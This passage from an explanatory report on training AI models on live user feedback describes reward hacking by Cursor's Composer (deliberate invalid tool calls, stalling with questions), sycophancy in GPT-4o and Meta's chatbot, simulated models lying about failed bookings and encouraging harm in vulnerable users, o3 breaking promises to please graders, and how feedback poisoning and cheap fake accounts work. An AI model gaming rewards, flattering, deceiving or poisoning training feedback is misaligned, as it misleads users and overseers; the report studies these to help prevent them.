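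The training method, policy gradient, uses the rewards that the current model's outputs receive to estimate how to change its weights. The estimate is valid only if the data came from that same version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to give the new version to users before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab would receive 25 to 33 million requests.

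The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer has a harder job than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described how Cursor had extended live training to Composer.

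Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. These can be very realistic, because one computer can reproduce what another does. But the real environment also includes the person who gives the instructions, reads the results and changes their mind. Jackson and colleagues argue that this person is much harder to simulate than the computer, and that an artificial user adds errors of its own. Live training avoids the problem by learning from real users, in the following cycle:

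1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from these interactions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates from the rewards how to adjust all of the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own coding benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant losses in ability.
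5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. As with Tab, Cursor wants the cycle to be short so that nearly all the data come from the version it is training. User behaviour is a noisy signal, so each update needs a large batch of data. A company whose product has few users could copy the software but would wait a long time for enough responses.

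Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The changes are all improvements, but they are modest. If the percentages are relative and 80 of every 100 edits stayed before, about 82 stay now. Cursor did not report starting rates, sample sizes, margins of error or how many cycles produced the gain. The shorter wait may also have pleased users regardless of the quality of the code.

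Another difficulty is that Cursor both trains and judges Composer on user responses. The test shows that training moved those responses in the intended direction. To find out whether the code improved, Cursor would need a measure that was not part of the reward, such as the number of bugs programmers find a month later in the edits users kept.

### How Composer avoided bad scores

Composer also learned some behaviour that Cursor did not want. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking during live training, where the model got a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

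Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, presumably because it looked like useless data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, since a discarded example could not earn a bad score.

With made-up rewards of 1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call gets no reward or penalty, so it effectively scores 0. Each penalty makes an honest attempt less likely and other outputs, including broken calls, more likely. This can happen without any plan to deceive. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, an honest attempt is again the better choice because it averages −0.4.

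A reward rule that works in one product can create a loophole in another. Tab, like Composer, had an option with a reward of 0, which was to show no suggestion. This worked as intended because a programmer who hasn't asked for anything loses little when no suggestion appears. But someone who has given Composer a task does lose something when it doesn't try.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward function, the reward never encouraged it to return to editing. Without a change, the rate of edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the rate stabilised.

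This kind of hack can also make a success measure look better. Imagine 100 requests, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard, and suppose users keep 90% of the easy edits and 50% of the hard ones:

| Behaviour | Edits made | Edits kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits every time | 100 | 74 | 74% |
| Asks a question on every hard request | 60 | 54 | 90% |

The share of edits kept rises by 16 percentage points, but users end up with 20 fewer useful edits. Nothing in Cursor's account suggests that the 2.28% gain came about this way, and the fall in dissatisfied messages is evidence against it. Still, a team that tracks the share of edits kept should also track the number of edits.

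### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because any flaw in how the company collects data or calculates rewards can become a loophole. But they think cheating is more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get work done and will notice if it isn't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

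That condition assumes away the problem, because a model can hack a reward only where the reward fails to capture what people want. Cursor's examples also give the argument little support. A user whose task ended in a broken tool call may well have noticed, but Cursor discarded the example, so the failure never counted against the model. A clarifying question usually looks reasonable to the person who receives it, and the fault showed up only in the overall editing rate, which no single user could see.

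In another experiment, users rewarded the hack themselves. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of the replies from Meta's AI chatbot would get a heart from users. They used its predictions as a reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, to train three versions of the chatbot, each with a different weight on the predicted hearts. They then gave the versions to randomly chosen users, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

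| Weight on hearts | Heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Training on hearts therefore taught the model to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes did so mid-conversation. When one user repeatedly typed gibberish, it answered with a new farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

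The number of hearts did not reveal the problem with early goodbyes, because it rose. Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, so a 28% rise means roughly 1,280 hearts per million replies, up from 1,000. When an early goodbye annoyed a user, the reply got no heart, just like nearly every other reply. The researchers found the problem by reading the replies and counting the goodbyes. Similarly, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 that made the model flatter users, although early users had liked it.

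Hearts are a cruder signal than kept edits, so the result does not apply directly to Cursor. The fall in helpfulness was measured by a model trained on paid annotators' judgements, and users may have disagreed with those annotators. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, companionship and relationship support, where a warmer tone may be much of what people want. But the goodbyes to gibberish helped nobody, and live users did not stop them.

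Users also can't penalise faults they don't notice in time. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The user will probably reject an edit that crashes the program, but will keep one that opens a security hole nobody finds for six months, and training then makes similar edits more likely.

Careful monitoring can catch cheating in a simulation as well as with real users. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on large numbers of artificial tasks, including some that required it to rebuild a deleted feature. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and once decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface it was meant to work out. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools.

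The better argument for live training is that a model trained on real work has no simulation to exploit. Federico Cassano, a researcher at Cursor, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake and then behave differently from how it does with customers. A model trained on real work can still exploit the reward, so Cursor's argument holds where the reward reflects what users want and users can notice faults soon enough to react.

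### Matching the pace of learning to the product

Tab suits fast retraining unusually well. Programmers judge each suggestion within seconds, a bad one wastes little more than a glance, and hundreds of millions of requests a day provide plenty of data. Composer fits less well, because a mistake in its code may take longer to notice and more work to fix. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as Composer takes on tasks that run for hours, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished piece of work. They are also considering versions for particular organisations, which would limit how far a bad update spreads but leave each version with less data to learn from.

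Cursor's newer model, Grok 4.5, learns from users more slowly. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor trained it with SpaceX's AI division and released it in July 2026. The training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor that record how developers work with code, tools and AI agents. Unlike Composer, Grok 4.5 is also meant for finance, legal work and other office tasks, so programmers' habits may now influence a model used by people who don't program. A slower schedule leaves more time to look for such effects before release.

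A company that trains on its users' work has to keep its tests out of the training data, because a model that has seen the answers can pass a test without having the ability it should measure. Cursor found that it had accidentally trained Grok 4.5 on an earlier copy of its own codebase, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, a benchmark Cursor also uses to help decide whether to release each new Composer model. Cursor could not tell how large the advantage was, and it removed the copy from the data for future models.

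A small product may receive too little feedback to justify training on it. If the public library's chatbot receives 100 messages a day and its users give hearts as rarely as Meta's did, it will collect one heart every ten days. The library would do better to keep the weights fixed, have staff read the failed conversations, and correct the instructions by hand, testing each change before it goes live. It could store a reader's preferred language in memory, where a mistake would affect only that reader and a librarian could delete it.

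## Deciding how much weight user approval should carry

A company with millions of users collects enough thumb and heart ratings to train on, and has to decide how much weight to give them relative to its other measures of a good reply. Some people rate dishonestly to steer the system, which calls for separate defences. But most of the Meta users who pressed the heart presumably meant it, and training on those ratings still made the chatbot less helpful.

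### Why honest ratings can mislead

Few users rate responses, and those who do are not typical. Han and colleagues found that heart reactions clustered in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who looked up a tax rule and left without rating the answer has almost no influence on a model trained on these reactions. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave correct refusals low scores because people rarely give hearts to refusals.

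People also rate a reply before they know its consequences. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to examine more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The classifier flagged those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a conspiracy theory or scripting a break-up message. Flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

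Ratings varied among conversations where users showed signs of actual harm. When people had acted on Claude's advice, often with regret, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average. It was above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false. These ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply.

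Finally, ratings measure how much users like a reply, which depends only partly on its quality. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected if they had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Nearly half of the participants chose one of the other two, so a preference for flattery is common but far from universal.

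### How OpenAI came to release a flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, flatter users, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

After training a model on examples of ideal replies, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

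OpenAI's April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score replies to fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, as the testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well, a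 decision it later called "the wrong call".

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early use and user feedback; by Sunday the problem was clear |
| Late Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

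The updated model complimented users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as well as side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so OpenAI, like Cursor with Composer, was partly judging the model on a signal it had trained on. The testers' unease was independent of the reward, but it was vague, and a company that stopped every release for that reason would release very little. The more avoidable mistake was having no test for a fault the team already knew about.

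It is still uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer one, it called its explanation an early assessment and said memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. It did not publish the weights or a comparison of the update with and without the new signal.

### How much weight is too much

A small example shows how the weight can decide which behaviour training favours. Someone asks about a bad business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on approval, and a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries a share w of the weight, the totals are

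candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The flattering reply wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.3, which means when w is above 3/7, or about 43%.

| Weight on approval | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

No single approval weight is safe for every question. If the candid reply scores higher by a on the main reward and the flattering reply scores higher by b on approval, the flattering reply wins once approval's share of the total weight exceeds a/(a + b). When someone asks whether to send an angry letter, the two replies might score almost the same on the main reward, so a could be only 0.05. With b still at 0.4, flattery then wins once approval carries more than 11% of the weight.

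The flattering reply can also come out ahead without anyone raising the weight on approval. With 60% of the weight on the main reward and 40% on approval, the candid reply scores slightly higher. Designers might then move 10% of the weight from the main reward to a third signal, for up-to-date information. If both replies do equally well on that signal, it doesn't affect the comparison, and the other two signals give the candid reply 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60 and the flattering one 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.61. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, where each change had looked fine separately.

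Whether a lead of 0.01 matters depends on how strong the training is. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses a standard idealised formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The formula multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β the strength of the training, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model originally flatters 20% of the time, and approval carries half the weight, so that flattery leads by 0.05. Training raises the rate of flattery to 29% with β at 10 and to 65% with β at 40.

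Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models, which predict human preferences, favour agreement with a user's mistake. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply was sycophantic more often on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. An average over all questions can therefore hide a rise in sycophancy on some of them.

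They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the reply that confirms it. They did not test this, but thumbs-up buttons in chatbots collect ratings from the same people who ask the questions.

### How much sycophancy comes from feedback at all

Many researchers trace sycophancy to training on human preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. Newer evidence suggests much of the behaviour is present before this training begins.

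In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Three sycophancy tests measured whether a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, whether it echoes the user's opinions, and whether it protects the user's self-image when giving advice. After the models had learned from example answers, but before any preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during a later stage that rewards verifiable answers.

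*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences. The replies people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and they often favoured agreement most strongly where it was appropriate.

These results don't rule out users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's flattery. The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on fixed sets of comparisons, whereas ChatGPT's users were rating replies to their own messages. GPT-4o had also been through earlier rounds of such training before the April update made it noticeably worse. But removing approval from the reward won't necessarily make a model candid. The example answers may already teach flattery, so they need checking too.

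### Models that flatter only the users who reward it

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation how much training on user approval could change a model's behavior. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. It talked to users played by other language models, who asked for emotional support, travel bookings, advice about risky choices, or views on politics. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on those with the best and worst ratings.

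Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded. In the support conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted such encouragement.

In the best-known experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their background details and encouraged them, while it continued to advise everyone else properly. A hypothetical example shows why training favours this and why a company could miss it. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users approve of sound advice 90% of the time, while the other 20 approve of it 20% of the time and of encouragement 90% of the time. Encouraging only those 20 raises their approval from 20% to 90%, but raises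 overall approval only from 88.6% to 90%.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 × 90% + 0.02 × 20% = 88.6% |
| Encouragement for the 20, sound advice for the rest | 90% |

On a dashboard, that would look like a modest improvement.

The fixes that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to improve the support conversations, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the trained model then learned to talk people out of travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

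Since every user was simulated, the experiment shows that a model can learn in training to find and exploit such a minority, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers also built in some of the incentives. In the conversations about risky choices, for example, users who took the harmful option had a good experience and then rated the model higher, a setup the researchers call unrealistic.

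The evidence since then is less alarming but points in the same direction. GPT-4o flattered users in general, and OpenAI did not report that it had targeted particular users. Sharma and colleagues found severe risks of distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand Claude conversations. They also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would encourage such conversations. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts written to provoke harmful replies, then used the preference model to pick the best. This did not substantially change the share of harmful replies, so the preference model offered no real protection against these conversations, but it did not favour them as users' raw thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had. The prompts were artificial, and the AI that classified the replies was inconsistent, so a small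 effect could have gone unnoticed.

### What users say in their replies

Users rarely press a feedback button, but they often respond in words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in WildChat and LMSYS, another public collection of conversations. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, such as a request to label the y-axis of a chart. Most of the feedback was critical.

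Users' praise was less trustworthy than their complaints. In LMSYS, much of the praise came from people who were trying to bypass a model's safeguards and were encouraging it to continue. Complaints were more informative because they usually followed an unsatisfactory answer and rarely a refusal.

Liu and colleagues then trained small models on this feedback in several ways. These are the results for Vicuna-7B with LMSYS conversations, on a test of short questions (MT-Bench) and a harder one made from real requests (WildBench):

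| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Favour praised replies over criticised ones | 6.09 | 21.3 |
| Imitate new replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote without seeing the complaint | 6.53 | 28.7 |
| Imitate new replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote after reading the complaint | 6.68 | 24.5 |

Training the model to treat praised responses as good and criticized ones as bad did not improve it on the short questions and made it worse on the hard ones from WildBench. Training it to imitate a stronger model helped on both. Showing the stronger model the user's complaint helped slightly more on the short questions, but more than cancelled the gain from imitation on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state exactly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows them less closely.

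Results depend on how the follow-up messages are used, since *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* reported gains from WildChat with a different method. Still, complaints seem more reliable for finding where a model fails than for training it directly.

### Models that side with whatever scores them

Choosing good weights may not be enough if a model learns to aim at the automated process that scores its outputs, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the "grader". In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and came from different points in one reinforcement learning run.

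A model that acts to please its grader and one that acts to serve its users behave alike when the grader and users want the same thing. To tell these motives apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Any difference in the copies' behavior then shows whose wishes the model follows.

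In one coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates of broken promises:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
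| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The same trend appeared when the researchers tested harmless coding style choices on which the grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. Over the run, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

The models were unfinished and the grader in the documents scored code, so the study does not show that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has the same effect. If it did, the model would aim at whatever earns a thumbs-up, which is not always what the user would want on reflection. The result also complicates testing, since a model might answer candidly in a sycophancy test only because it expects the test to reward candor. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues published, the model decided to follow users' preferences, reasoning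 that graders would reward this.

### The case for using approval anyway

The usual alternative to user feedback is the judgement of paid annotators, who follow guidelines that researchers wrote. Han and colleagues argue that the annotators' priorities can differ from those of ordinary users, who have their own goals and values. A company that ignored its users' ratings would rely on its own idea of what they need.

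Ratings also carry information. Among new users of Meta's chatbot, a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still using it in the second week, and the same difference in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. This is only a correlation, and people also return to products that are bad for them, but it suggests that hearts reflect more than a passing mood. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained on hearts, the average score from the model that predicted hearts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Meta could therefore use the model to spot an update that people would dislike before releasing it.

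OpenAI likewise defends thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognize within three days that the GPT-4o update was a mistake.

This evidence supports using approval to find faults and compare versions. It gives weaker support for weighting approval heavily in training, because the correlation of 0.95 came from versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. When Meta did train for hearts, the model learned to earn them by saying goodbye.

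### Limiting what approval can outweigh

Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted sum with a rule that counts hearts only if a reply's helpfulness score is high. In the business-plan example, approval might count only for replies that score at least 0.7 on the main reward. The flattering reply scores 0.5, so its hearts would be ignored. Approval would then help choose only between replies that are already good, such as a blunt correction and a kind one. The rule fails where the main reward also gives flattering replies high scores.

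Shapira and colleagues propose penalising any reply that endorses a user's false belief. They prove which penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the earlier example, where flattery led by 0.05, the penalty is exactly 0.05, and the model continues to flatter 20% of the time because the penalty doesn't remove sycophancy that existed before training. The method also needs software that reliably recognises these endorsements, and a model may learn to exploit that software's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

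### Asking again later

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". One way to do this is to ask people for a rating after seeing the result. *RLHS* (2025) describes a faster version, in which raters see a simulated outcome of the advice before they judge it. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this method produced more useful advice than immediate ratings, and satisfaction remained high.

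A company could also ask a sample of users a week later whether they sent the letter and whether they are glad they did. These later ratings would reveal the regretted messages that Sharma and colleagues found, but probably not the false beliefs, which most of the affected users still held. Retention is a poor substitute because people who have become dependent on a chatbot also come back. Han and colleagues add that retention is much harder to predict from individual replies.

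### Testing for sycophancy and letting people block a launch

A test for sycophancy should judge replies by something other than approval. One simple method is to ask the same factual question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and count how often the answer changes. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, general tests missed the targeted behaviour, which suggests adding users who seem lonely, gullible or in crisis, and reading replies to the kinds of conversations used in training. Rarer faults take more conversations to detect.

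OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. OpenAI also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some updates first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

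Testers' power to block an update works better if they can turn a vague objection into a specific one. If a tester finds a new version slightly off, the team could take 50 risky plans that users might describe and collect a reply to each from the old and new versions. Colleagues who don't know which version wrote each reply could then mark the ones that endorse the plan. If the old version endorses 8 of the 50 and the new one 20, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The exercise takes perhaps a day, and the team can keep the 50 plans as a permanent test for later updates.

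## Protecting the feedback from users who try to steer the system

Feedback poisoning means giving false or selective feedback to change how a model treats other users. Tay's attackers typed the abuse they wanted the bot to post, but someone who poisons feedback uses the ratings, reports and clicks that a company collects for training.

Some users give false feedback to steer what a system learns. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how advanced spammer groups reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to try to teach Gmail's filter to let similar emails through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Users can also give false feedback to hurt a rival or an enemy. In 2017, 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's standing in the app stores. Bursztein advises designers to assume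 that attackers will abuse any feedback mechanism, and never to let feedback trigger a penalty until someone has checked that it is genuine.

### Why companies expected honest users to drown out attackers

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), a study from MIT, gives three reasons why many people considered user ratings a low-risk source of training data. First, each user's ratings are diluted by everyone else's. If one account supplies 200 of 2 million ratings, its share is 0.01%, which looks too small to matter. Second, many researchers believed that training on preferences changes a model's tone and style but not its knowledge. Third, users can only rate what the model wrote, so they can't write training examples themselves.

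Diluting false ratings with honest ones works only if the honest ones contradict them. A million honest ratings of recipes and cover letters contain no information about whether an obscure animal exists, so they do little to offset 200 false ratings on that subject.

### What ordinary users could change in the MIT experiments

Hillel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on another open model, Qwen 2.5-7B. In the main experiments they trained on 2,000 rated replies. The simulated attacker supplied 10%, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The attacker could only write prompts and rate replies. They wrote prompts that led the model to produce a false statement some of the time and a harmless one the rest of the time, and then rated the false one up.

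The false content consisted of descriptions of an invented animal called a "wag", fake financial news such as a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500, and computer code that doesn't check that a server is genuine. Without that check, a criminal can intercept private data.

The researchers first measured an upper bound by writing the false training examples directly, which ordinary users can't do. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended ones. Preference training can therefore teach a model false facts. Attackers with ordinary access did less well:

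| False content | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Rose from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on the method | Almost no effect |
| Fake financial news | Rose from 34% to about 81% | Almost no effect |
| Insecure code | Rose to 53% | 60% |

The open-ended results matter more because few people ask chatbots multiple-choice questions. For the animal and the news, the model went back to its original answers even with 5,000 items, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 items, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers contained false content. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do, such as writing careless code, than to override facts it has learned. This evidence suggests that feedback poisoning is a greater risk for a coding assistant than for a system that answers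 factual questions.

The attack barely changed the model's general ability, so a company that checked only general ability could have released the poisoned model without noticing. On TinyMMLU, a short test covering many school and university subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the upper-bound experiment and 62.9% after it. In the invented-animal experiment with ordinary access, its score stayed around 60%.

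The researchers also used the fake news to test whether ordinary items would dilute the poisoned ones. A hundred poisoned items were enough for a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when ordinary items outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1. The attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned items than on their share. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned items all pushing the model in one direction while the ordinary ones concern other subjects. If so, dilution should work better on subjects that many honest users also rate.

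Other work is more reassuring. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues, which found that an attacker who adds false comparisons to the training data may need many of them. The training method also seems to matter. Most of the MIT experiments used KTO, which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of replies, the researchers reported effects of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. These effects look far weaker than those with KTO, although the researchers call them comparable.

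Both models were small, and the researchers assigned the ratings themselves. They also could not test the private safeguards of commercial systems. GPT-5, a much larger model, produced the attacker's statement in 43% of attempts, so attackers could get a frontier model to write text they would want to rate highly. But the researchers did not train GPT-5 on such ratings, so the experiments do not show how much such training would change its later answers.

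### Capping what each account can contribute

Bursztein recommends limiting how many training examples each user can supply. Suppose a company has collected 2,000 items and one account supplied 200 of them, or 10%. With a cap of five items per account, and no honest account above the cap, the attacker's share becomes

5 / (1,800 + 5) ≈ 0.3%

To supply 200 items again, the attacker needs 200 / 5 = 40 accounts. The cap therefore helps only if accounts are hard to create.

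*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) turns this into a formula. The study concerns Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by asking visitors which of two anonymous replies is better. If N is the number of false votes and m the most that one account can cast, the attacker pays

⌈N/m⌉ × (cost per account) + N × (cost per vote) + preparation

The brackets mean rounding up. Many sites ask new users to enter a code from a text message, and there is a market in fake verifications. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

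| Country | Price per verification | Price for 40 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $4.00 |
| United States | $0.26 | $10.40 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $197.20 |

When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. At 21%, an attacker would need about 190 attempts to get 40 accounts, which would still cost only about $50. A company could raise the price by counting ratings only from paying customers. At $20 a month each, 40 accounts would cost $800 a month, but ratings from people on the free version would no longer count.

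A cap also discards honest feedback. If 60 of the honest users in the example had supplied 12 items each, a cap of five would remove 420 of the 1,800 honest items, perhaps from the people who report faults most carefully. The Chatbot Arena study suggests basing the cap on how much feedback honest users normally give, for instance the median, but a cap at the median could restrict nearly half of those users.

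Bursztein's softer alternative is to give each additional item from the same user less weight. If the second item counts as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, 200 items from one account count as about 5.9 items. An honest user still gains a little influence with each report, but 12 reports count as only about 3.1.

### Checking where the ratings come from

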